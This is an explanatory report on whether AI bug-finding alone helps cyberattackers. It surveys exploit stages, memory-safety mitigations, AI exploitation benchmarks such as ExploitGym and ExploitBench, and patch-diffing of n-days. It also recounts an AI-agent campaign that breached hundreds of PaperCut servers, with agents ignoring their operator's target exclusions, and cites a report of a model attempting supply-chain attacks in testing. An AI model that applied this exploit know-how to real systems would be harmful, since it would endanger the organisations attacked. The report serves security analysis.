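# Soft targets and whether AI bug discovery alone gives cyberattackers uplift

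## The steps from a software flaw to a successful attack

A vulnerability (a bug, or flaw) is a mistake in software that could let someone do what the software should forbid. AI systems have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, but researchers disagree about how much that skill alone helps attackers. Some think it already helps a great deal, because many real systems are old, unpatched or badly protected, and an attacker needs little more than a bug to break into them. Others reply that AI's help is worrying only if it lets attackers break into well-defended targets, and that finding a bug is a small part of that job.

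Security professionals usually describe an attack as a chain of stages. The best-known version comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses it to decide what to test in AI models. The chain has seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (preparing the tools), delivery, exploitation, installation (gaining a lasting foothold), command and control (steering the compromised machine remotely), and actions on objectives (doing what the attacker came to do). It includes little detail on how attackers turn a bug into a tool, which is the part in dispute.

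### From a bug to a working exploit

Suppose three thousand dental clinics run the same booking server, which lets patients upload X-ray images. An attacker, or the attacker's AI, reads the server's code and notices that the image reader doesn't check whether the size listed in a file is correct. A file with a false size could make the program write data past the end of the memory it has set aside.

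At this stage the flaw is only suspected, and such suspicions are often wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

The attacker next builds a faulty image and uploads it to a test copy of the server, which crashes. That image is a proof-of-concept crash, an input that triggers the vulnerability and so shows that it is real and reachable. It does not show that anyone can use the bug for harm. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction to explain why older benchmarks were not informative enough. With the crash alone, the attacker could take a clinic's bookings offline until somebody restarted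 the server, but could not steal the patient records.

Stealing the records takes an exploit, a working method that turns a vulnerability into a security breach, such as running the attacker's own code on the server. The crash happened because stray data landed in an arbitrary place in memory, but an exploit requires the attacker to control both the data and where it goes. Attackers usually build this control in pieces, which security researchers call primitives. They find a way to read memory that should be off limits, then a way to write to it, then combine the two to take control of the program. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between a crash and a working exploit as significant, because the exploit has to work inside a larger system and every layer of that system adds constraints. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker sometimes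 gets only one attempt, in which case a method that succeeds one time in ten is of little use.

Some of those constraints are mitigations, deliberate general protections that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. The clinic's operating system may shuffle memory addresses at every start, so the attacker no longer knows where the chosen place is. The image reader may run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot access the patient database. Getting past such protections is called a mitigation bypass, and it often requires further bugs, such as one that leaks an address and another that opens a way out of the sandbox. A single flaw in the image reader may therefore be of little use until the attacker finds the others.

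Some bugs let an attacker skip most of these steps. Suppose the same server doesn't check whether patients are requesting their own records. This is a logic flaw, an error in a program's rules that an attacker can abuse without corrupting memory. Shuffling memory addresses doesn't prevent the attack, because the program is running exactly as written. A clear description of this bug is already close to an exploit.

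### From an exploit to a loss

To use an exploit, an attacker has to learn which clinics run the server, which of them expose it to the internet, and which run a vulnerable version. If the maker has not yet issued a fix, the bug is a zero-day, and every clinic within reach is open to it. Once the maker publishes a fix, the bug becomes an n-day, which is publicly known but still exploitable wherever the update has not been installed. An attacker using an n-day does not have to discover the bug. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given system. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) says that most cyberattacks use known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched, and explains that IT teams test updates to avoid breaking things and that many updates require downtime.

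The attacker is then inside one machine, but the billing records and backups are probably on others, so the attacker must find passwords, move from machine to machine and avoid setting off alarms. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* separates this live intrusion from exploit development, which an attacker can do offline, without hurry, and with as many failed tries as the budget allows. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a small corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that it would take people 20 hours.

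In the last step, the attacker has to profit from the break-in or do the damage they intended. A ransomware gang has to lock enough of the clinic's files to disrupt its work, keep it from restoring them from backups, and collect payment. A data thief has to find a buyer or extort the victim, and a saboteur has to make the outage last. Many break-ins fail at this stage.

Many attacks don't involve a newly found bug. Rodriguez and colleagues built their tests around seven common types of attack, including phishing (tricking people into handing over access) and denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding). A model that only finds bugs doesn't help an attacker write a phishing email.

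### Soft targets and hardened targets

A soft target is a system that an attacker can breach without a mitigation bypass, because it is unpatched, lacks protections or has a logic flaw. Whole organisations can also be relatively soft targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, lists slow, bureaucratic patching, old custom-built code and heavy reliance on people among the weaknesses that will help AI-assisted attackers.

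People use "hardened" to describe two different conditions. Hardened software is promptly patched and has modern mitigations, so a single bug is of little use to an attacker. A hardened organisation runs such software and also has defenders who monitor its network and respond to suspicious activity. A dental chain with up-to-date machines but nobody reading the alerts is hardened only in the first, weaker sense, and an intruder who does get in can work for days without being stopped.

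The AI Security Institute's April simulation had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and it did not penalise the model for actions that would have triggered alerts. The institute therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Its later network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the network in every completed run. That is a large advance on attacking weakly defended networks. But no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result is therefore much more relevant to hardened systems than to organisations with active defenders.

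### What discovery might be sufficient for

The claim that discovery is sufficient can mean three things, and people often argue past one another by mixing them.

The claim that bug discovery alone gives attackers uplift can mean that an attacker who knows about a bug needs little extra skill to build a working exploit. Whether that is true depends on the kind of bug and the protections around it. It is roughly true of the missing permission check in the clinic's server, but false of the image bug if the server has a good sandbox.

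The claim that AI bug discovery alone gives attackers uplift can also mean that discovery is sufficient for a break-in. This requires more, since the attacker must also find a reachable victim who has not patched the flaw and get in without being stopped. Being able to choose the victim makes one part of this easier, because an attacker who would accept any of three thousand clinics does not need to breach a particular one.

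The strongest version of the claim is that finding bugs is enough to cause a measurable rise in harm, meaning more breaches or costlier ones across a target population (the systems or organisations the claim covers). A bug-finding model could lead to many break-ins without increasing overall harm if attackers only used new bugs in place of old ones. It could also increase overall harm even if attacks failed against nearly every target, as long as attempts were cheap and numerous enough.

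Recent evidence suggests that finding more bugs does not necessarily lead to more attacks. Software makers are fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 3 November. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

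Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help had confirmed exploitation. This count does not refute the claim that AI bug discovery alone helps attackers, because a published vulnerability is usually one that somebody reported so that the maker could fix it, while an attacker who finds a bug has good reason to keep it secret.

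### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more a given attacker achieves with AI than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the common usage as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. Testing a model alone does not measure uplift, because the model could find a thousand bugs without helping an attacker who already had more bugs than they had time to use.

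*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety threshold, which counts only the help a model gives beyond what public research and tools provide. The threshold is met only if that help enables a moderately skilled person both to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation. A model that could only discover vulnerabilities would not meet this threshold.

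Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turn the comparison into arithmetic. They first estimate risk for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate it again with AI. In simplified form:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

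An attack's chance of success depends on every step. Suppose a hypothetical attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable bug and, given the bug, a 5% chance of completing the remaining steps. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time. If AI raises the chance of finding a bug to 80%, the success rate rises fourfold, to 4%. But if the attacker could already get a usable bug 90% of the time, perhaps by reading public lists of n-days, perfect discovery would raise the success rate only from 4.5% to 5%. Improving a step that was already easy yields little uplift. In both cases, the success rate can't exceed 5%, the chance of completing the remaining steps, unless those steps also become easier.

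Bug discovery can also help attackers by letting them attempt more attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers have concentrated on widely used software because finding and exploiting a bug takes about the same effort however many victims it exposes. If AI reduces that effort, obscure and poorly maintained systems become worth attacking, even with unsophisticated bugs. Murray and colleagues call this increase in the number of attacks volume uplift. They distinguish it from efficacy uplift, a better chance of success per attack, and target uplift, the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. In much of the dispute over discovery, one side is discussing volume uplift and the other target uplift, so both can be right.

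### Why the argument is about discovery

The question of how much bug discovery alone helps criminals arose because AI models learned to find bugs before they could exploit them. Early in 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, but that several hundred attempts at exploitation had produced only two crude exploits, in a test setting without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic predicted that the gap between finding and exploiting bugs would not last long.

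The gap between AI models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them lasted a matter of weeks. Mythos Preview both found flaws and wrote working exploits for them. Epoch AI judged that its clear lead over earlier models was in exploit development, since they were already very good at discovery. The strongest models of late 2026 do both, though Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the top-tier challenges in a set of tests that included finding zero-days in real systems.

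The discovery-only case now mainly concerns weaker models and evidence that shows only discovery. In Epoch AI's own data, for example, the number of serious published vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Part of that increase may reflect the money behind the search, up to $100 million in model credits, rather than a better model. The figures count bugs that defenders found and recorded, but they don't show how many of those bugs an attacker could have turned into exploits, or against whom.

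## How protections change what a discovered bug is worth

### One bug on two servers

The image reader on the clinic's booking server uses the size listed in an uploaded file without checking it. If the server runs on an old machine with no mitigations, an attacker needs only this bug and one file to run their own code. The program copies the image into a small block of memory on the stack, where a program keeps its short-term working data. A return address near that block determines where the processor continues once the image reader has finished. An oversized image spills out of the block and overwrites the return address with one that points to instructions the attacker put in the image. When the image reader finishes, the processor runs those instructions.

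On a modern server, the same file would probably only cause a crash. The compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) has put a stack canary, a secret random value, between the block and the return address. The program checks the canary before using the address and shuts down if the canary has changed. To get further, the attacker has to learn the secret value or find a bug that writes to memory canaries don't cover.

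Even if the attacker manages that, the processor won't run the instructions in the image, because the operating system has marked that memory as data, which makes it non-executable. Attackers usually get around this by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, but they need to know where the fragments are, and address randomisation moves them every time the program starts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how randomisation affects attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. An attacker with a bug that writes to memory doesn't know where things are, and often needs a second bug that reads memory to find out.

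Control-flow checks restrict the attacker even after such a leak. The program compares a jump's destination with those its developers intended, and stops if there is no match. The attacker must then either use only permitted destinations or alter the program's data instead, such as the record of who is an administrator.

If all of this works, the attacker's code is running inside the image reader, but the attacker still needs a flaw in the reader's sandbox or the underlying operating system to get out. So on the protected server, the attacker may need to make a leak, the original overflow and a sandbox escape work together.

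Mitigations often have gaps. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old bug in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, and used it to take full control of the machine from across the network. No canary stopped the attack, because the compiler setting that FreeBSD used adds canaries only to functions that handle text-like data, and the block that this attack overflowed held integers. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone reading the source code might have expected a canary there. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the kernel's address. Without these two protections, a fully updated machine was a soft target for this attack.

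Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It did exploit kernel bugs when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four bugs to gain full control. Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that make exploitation tedious from those that impose a hard barrier, such as address randomisation and non-executable memory. They expect the first kind to weaken considerably, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at scale.

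### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much mitigations hinder an AI attacker. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 were in userspace programs (ordinary software that runs outside the operating system's core), 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the Linux kernel.

For each vulnerability, an AI agent received the source code, a running copy of the target, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. The agent had to use the bug to run code with privileges it should not have had, and prove this by retrieving a secret value. A second AI then read the record of the attempt to check that the agent had used the supplied bug. The test therefore covers roughly the work that remains after a model has found a bug.

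Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the mitigations off and a two-hour limit. They then turned the mitigations on and reran the tasks each model had solved. The mitigations for userspace programs were canaries and address randomisation. V8 had address randomisation and the heap sandbox, which confines a corrupted JavaScript object to its own region of memory. The kernel had address randomisation and a restriction on user namespaces, a Linux feature that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users.

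| Model | Userspace, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
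| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. The stronger the model, the less the mitigations cost it.

The results are less consistent across the three kinds of software. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits but only 23% of its userspace ones, while GPT-5.5 kept 11% in V8 and 36% in the kernel. The kernel counts are small enough that a few lucky runs would change these percentages. The V8 result may partly reflect the choice of bugs, because the set includes some flaws in the heap sandbox itself. Agents also knew some published ways to bypass that sandbox.

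Some agents got past address randomisation without a second bug, either by overwriting only the part of an address that randomisation leaves fixed or by guessing the few bits that vary.

One of GPT-5.4's V8 exploits shows how much mitigations can matter. The model was given a five-line input that crashed only a special debugging version of the engine and produced a harmless error message in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out what had caused the crash, found a variant that read memory it shouldn't, extended this to read any memory in the process, and then ran its own command. With address randomisation and the sandboxes back on, it could no longer run code.

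The drop from 157 to 45 probably overstates the effect of mitigations. Wang and colleagues reran only tasks that a model had already solved. Exploitation involves some luck, so the model would have failed a few of those tasks on a second attempt even with the mitigations still off, and it had no chance to offset those failures by solving tasks it had failed the first time. The two-hour limit also held Mythos Preview back. In a separate run with six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within 30 minutes.

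Not all of the 898 bugs have a known working exploit, and some may be impossible to exploit, so the success rate on exploitable bugs may be higher than the 17% that 157 out of 898 implies. Across all runs, including the longer ones, at least one model succeeded on 239 bugs. Many of the bugs came from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something breaks. In V8, agents did worse on these than on bugs people reported.

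A model that finds bugs in bulk will mostly find crashes that are of little use to an attacker. When Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, the model produced 595 crashes in the two least severe of five categories and took full control of the program's execution on ten targets.

Agents also often broke in using a different bug from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value on 226 tasks but used the supplied bug on only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 retrieved it on 210 and used the supplied bug on 120. Usually the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. Occasionally it concluded that the supplied bug was useless and looked for another. The headline figures exclude break-ins that used a different bug, which is reasonable for comparing models but understates the threat,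 since an attacker can use any bug that works. These break-ins also suggest that discovery and exploitation are hard to separate in practice, because a model good at finding bugs can sometimes avoid a difficult exploit by finding a bug that is easier to exploit.

### The Firefox tests

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser is the clearest record of how the gap between finding and exploiting bugs closed, because two models worked on the same bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 had built only two exploits from a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Carlini and colleagues turned those flaws into a benchmark for Mythos Preview, which usually succeeded, producing 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, which is most of the way to a working exploit. Since the bugs were the same, the improvement came from better exploit development.

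Both models attacked a test version of Firefox's web-page process that lacked the sandbox separating a web page from the rest of the computer. None of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer during normal browsing.

The result also depends heavily on two bugs. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, explains that the model received 50 categories of crash to work from. With the two easiest bugs removed, its rate of full code execution fell to 4.4%. Mythos Preview was very good at exploiting a couple of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, but it rarely exploited the rest. Most of the list's value to an attacker was in those two bugs, and a model that could only find bugs might not have been able to identify them.

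### ExploitBench

ExploitGym records only whether an agent ran its own code. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far each model got before it failed, using 41 V8 bugs with the engine's usual mitigations on, including the heap sandbox. Each model had three attempts per bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt (a turn is one round of thinking plus one action). Models also received the patch that fixes the bug, as an attacker exploiting an n-day would. Anthropic has tested n-day exploitation separately, and Axios reported that Mythos Preview built its first exploit for a patched Windows kernel bug within 31 minutes.

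Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities on five levels and checked each one automatically with secret values that changed from run to run. The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which five of the nine models reached each level. A primitive is a controlled way to read, write or locate memory.

| Model | Runs the faulty code | Triggers the bug | Primitive inside the heap sandbox | Primitive outside it | Runs its own code |
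|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 could all turn a V8 bug into something useful, but almost never got it past the heap sandbox. GPT-5.5 did exploit one bug to run its own code when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Similarly, in ExploitGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 exploited a few V8 bugs with the mitigations off and none with them on. For these models, whether a bug was worth anything depended mostly on one well-designed mitigation.

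Even reaching the top level doesn't compromise the whole computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of a whole browser tab, which still leaves the attacker inside the browser's process sandbox. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether the exploits would get past security software or work when the attacker didn't know the target's exact software version.

Lee and Brumley think the weaker models failed because they couldn't reason well enough. They doubt more turns would have helped, since failed attempts often ended with turns left over. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, give some reason to question this. They noticed that models often give up, so they took two models with downloadable weights, told them to carry on whenever they stopped, and allowed up to 2,000 turns. They also kept the models from recording a goal as impossible in their notes just because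 earlier attempts had failed.

On the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited, one of these models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, rose from 32.4% to 67.0% of the 16 capabilities. GPT-5.5 had reached 58.6% on the same bugs in 300 turns. The gains shrank as the runs went on, and the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained about half as much on the bugs that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit. Still, a score of zero in a short test is weak evidence that a patient attacker would also fail, especially with a model that anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

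### Newer models

Scores have risen quickly since May. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. OpenAI ran its own models without a time limit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the two-hour results. They are also overall scores, so they don't show how much mitigations still lower performance.

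The perfect ExploitBench score needs some discounting. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the model had the patch and suitable tools, made five attempts per bug, and may have seen the bugs in training. OpenAI shared the concern about training data and assembled 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026. On these, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code 39.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 11.5% with looser limits. Some of the 20 bugs may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score could be below 100%.

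GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days during that test and used them in an exploit chain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a separate expert-led assessment in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The Firefox and V8 tests left out the sandbox escape. GPT-6 Astra still failed the top-tier challenges in Irregular's tests, but its success rate on the level below was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

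### What this means for a model that only finds bugs

The weaker models' results in ExploitGym roughly indicate what a bug is worth to an unskilled attacker who relies on AI for everything after discovery. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities, but when given 898 of them, with a triggering input for each, it exploited 15 with the mitigations off and none with them on. A typical memory bug is therefore worth little to such an attacker even when the software is unprotected, and almost nothing when it is protected.

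But these tests count an attack as successful only if it runs code. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash any machine that answers ordinary internet connections. An attacker could use that bug to knock a service offline without running code, but ExploitGym would score it as a failure. The tests also concentrate on memory corruption, so they provide very little evidence about logic flaws.

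These results also don't show how much discovery would help a skilled attacker, because no people took part. An experienced exploit developer with the same 898 crashes could discard the hopeless ones and might do far better than Opus 4.6.

For an attacker like that, mitigations can even make discovery more valuable. Suppose AI raises the chance of finding any particular kind of bug from 20% to 80%. If a target takes one bug to exploit, the attacker becomes four times as likely to have it. If it takes three separate bugs, the chance of having all of them rises from 0.8% to about 51%, a 64-fold increase (assuming that finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the others). An attacker who can't combine three bugs into a working exploit gains nothing from this increase.

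## Known flaws left unpatched

An attacker who wants to break into a clinic's booking server can search its code for a bug or wait for the maker to fix one. Waiting is often easier, because the fix shows where the bug was and many clinics take weeks to install it.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

Suppose the maker learns about the image bug and publishes an update. The attacker compares the old version with the new one, a technique called patch diffing. Nearly all the code is the same, but the new image reader has an extra line that checks the size listed in the file before copying the image. That line reveals the flaw, and the remaining work is the same as for any other bug.

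Comparing the code before and after a patch is easy with open-source software, and the fix often appears in the public code well before users can install it. The comparison is harder when the maker publishes only the compiled program, because the attacker then needs a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code, usually without the names that explain what each part does.

Skilled people can work out a flaw from its fix within a day. cPanel makes a control panel that web-hosting companies use to run their servers. On 28 April 2026 it published a notice about a flaw that let attackers skip the login, and it released a fixed version about four and a half hours later. The *cpanel sessionscribe field notes* from rfxn describe how defenders took the fixed version apart that same evening to identify the flaw and write better rules for blocking attacks. The security company watchTowr published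 a working demonstration of the attack 27 hours after the notice.

Some attackers didn't need the patch to find the cPanel flaw. According to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026), the hosting company KnownHost saw attempts to exploit it as early as 23 February, about 64 days before the notice.

### Why n-days are weak evidence for discovery alone

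An attacker using n-days, which are flaws already publicly known, can skip bug discovery, so the huge number of unpatched systems does not show that AI bug discovery already helps attackers a great deal. AI can still help this attacker by writing the exploit, choosing victims and carrying out the break-ins. A model that could only find bugs, however well, would save the attacker little more than the time it takes to read a patch.

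The zero-day attacks in the 64 days before cPanel's notice are better evidence that finding new bugs helps attackers, since somebody had found the flaw independently and was trying it on servers that nobody could have patched. But they don't show that a bug-finding model would help anyone attack systems whose owners are slow to update.

AI bug discovery contributes indirectly to n-day attacks, because when defenders find and patch a bug, attackers can study the patch. Published vulnerabilities surged after Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview, which probably increased the supply of n-days for attackers, including attackers who have no bug-finding model of their own. The harm depends on how quickly attackers can exploit a patched bug and how quickly everyone else installs the patch.

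### Anthropic's test of n-day exploits

Patch diffing used to be slow work for specialists, which gave defenders time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that work Anthropic's models could do on their own, with the safeguards on its public models turned off.

The first test used 18 security patches for the JavaScript engine in Firefox. For each patch, the model received the lines of code the patch changed, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and Xiao and colleagues removed the test Mozilla's developers wrote for the fix, which could have revealed how to trigger the bug. A crash counted only if an input crashed the old version but not the new one.

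Mythos Preview produced such a crash for 14 of the 18 patches. The first took about 12 minutes, 13 took less than 40 minutes, and all 14 took roughly three hours. It then turned eight of the crashes into exploits that ran code outside the engine's restrictions, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours.

The second test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They gave each model the old and new compiled files, a decompiled version of the old one, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the 21 bugs. It used eight of them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine, at an average cost of about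 $2,000 per exploit. The first crash took 31 minutes, which Axios reported as the time to the first exploit.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 bugs as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used at least one with the lowest rating to gain full control. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be postponing fixes for some bugs that a model could exploit within hours.

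The results for Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic sells publicly, are more informative about discovery. Across both tests, it triggered 26 of the 39 bugs, not far behind Mythos Preview's 32. But it produced only two exploits, both in Firefox, while Mythos Preview produced 16. In several Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 found ways to read memory, write memory and defeat address randomisation, but couldn't combine them into an attack. Both models were given the fix, so the eightfold difference in exploits came almost entirely from what they could do after locating the bug.

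These exploits would not have been enough for an attack on their own. Xiao and colleagues tested the Firefox engine outside the browser, so the exploits didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox. To exploit any of the Windows bugs, an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. The researchers also note that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further time and money.

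They also say that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. The study supports this claim less well, because Anthropic's researchers prepared the decompiled files, set up the test machines and checked the results, and no novices took part. It does show that someone who can set up such a system no longer needs weeks of a specialist's time for each bug.

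### How long the patch gap lasts

Xiao and colleagues compare the models' times with older cases. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

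The comparison exaggerates the speed-up somewhat. The older figures measure the time until an attack or exploit appeared, including any time when nobody was working on one, while the figures for Mythos Preview measure only the hours it spent on the task. The cPanel demonstration is a fairer comparison, and it took a little over a day.

Installing patches still takes much longer than that, even with good arrangements. For the Firefox bugs in the study, the median gap between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release of a fixed browser was 19 days, during which ordinary users couldn't protect themselves by updating. Mozilla has since begun releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force a restart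 until day 11. Xiao and colleagues regard both as fast, and say organisations typically take many weeks or months to fix vulnerabilities in business software. Some devices never receive patches at all.

An exploit that took a month to write would have been ready only after most computers on Autopatch were patched, but one written in a few hours can reach nearly all of them if the attacker has a way in. Faster exploit writing therefore leaves even well-run organisations vulnerable for some days after each patch, whereas n-days used to be a problem mainly for organisations that were slow to patch.

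### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, companies and governments use to manage printers. On Thursday 27 August 2026 it warned customers that attackers were exploiting two flaws in the software, and it released a patch. The patch didn't fully fix them, so the company issued another on Friday (Greig, 2026, *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks*). The French government's cybersecurity agency published an advisory the same day, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Papercut*. The first attackers had therefore used zero-days, but by Monday 31 August, when a much larger AI-run campaign began, the flaws were public and a better patch had been available for one weekend.

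The flaws were also easy to use, which made any unpatched server reachable from the internet a soft target. According to the official description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-81578* (2026), one flaw is that the software acts on some administrative requests before it has finished checking whether the sender is allowed to make them. Address randomisation does not stop this because it is a logic flaw. The other flaw lets the attacker run code. PaperCut's server runs with the highest Windows privileges by default, so an attacker who got in controlled the machine immediately.

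GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reconstructs the campaign from the security company's own monitoring. An attacker, probably a Russian speaker, first built a private test network containing a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and a server running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The attacker used AI to develop exploits, tested them on this network, and meanwhile compiled lists of real targets with a commercial internet-scanning service.

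Once the exploits worked and could steal passwords on the test network, the attacker sent hundreds of AI agents against the targets on the lists. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model use tools and run commands, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also had publicly available hacking tools, as The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes.

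The attacker started with an empty workspace and made the first real break-in less than four hours later. At one point the attacker compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds. The campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. More than half of the organisations were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than a decision to attack schools.

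The campaign was much less successful after the initial break-in. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports that the agents stole login details from 280 victims and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained control of the whole network at only 12, or about 3%. Taking control took seven minutes at one American high school. GreyNoise's counts don't show how many of the other networks had defences that stopped the agents and how many the agents didn't pursue.

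The human attacker set up the test network and listed 28 countries to avoid, while the agents did most of the work of breaking in. The agents didn't follow the instructions reliably, and GreyNoise found victims in several of the listed countries, including Russia and China.

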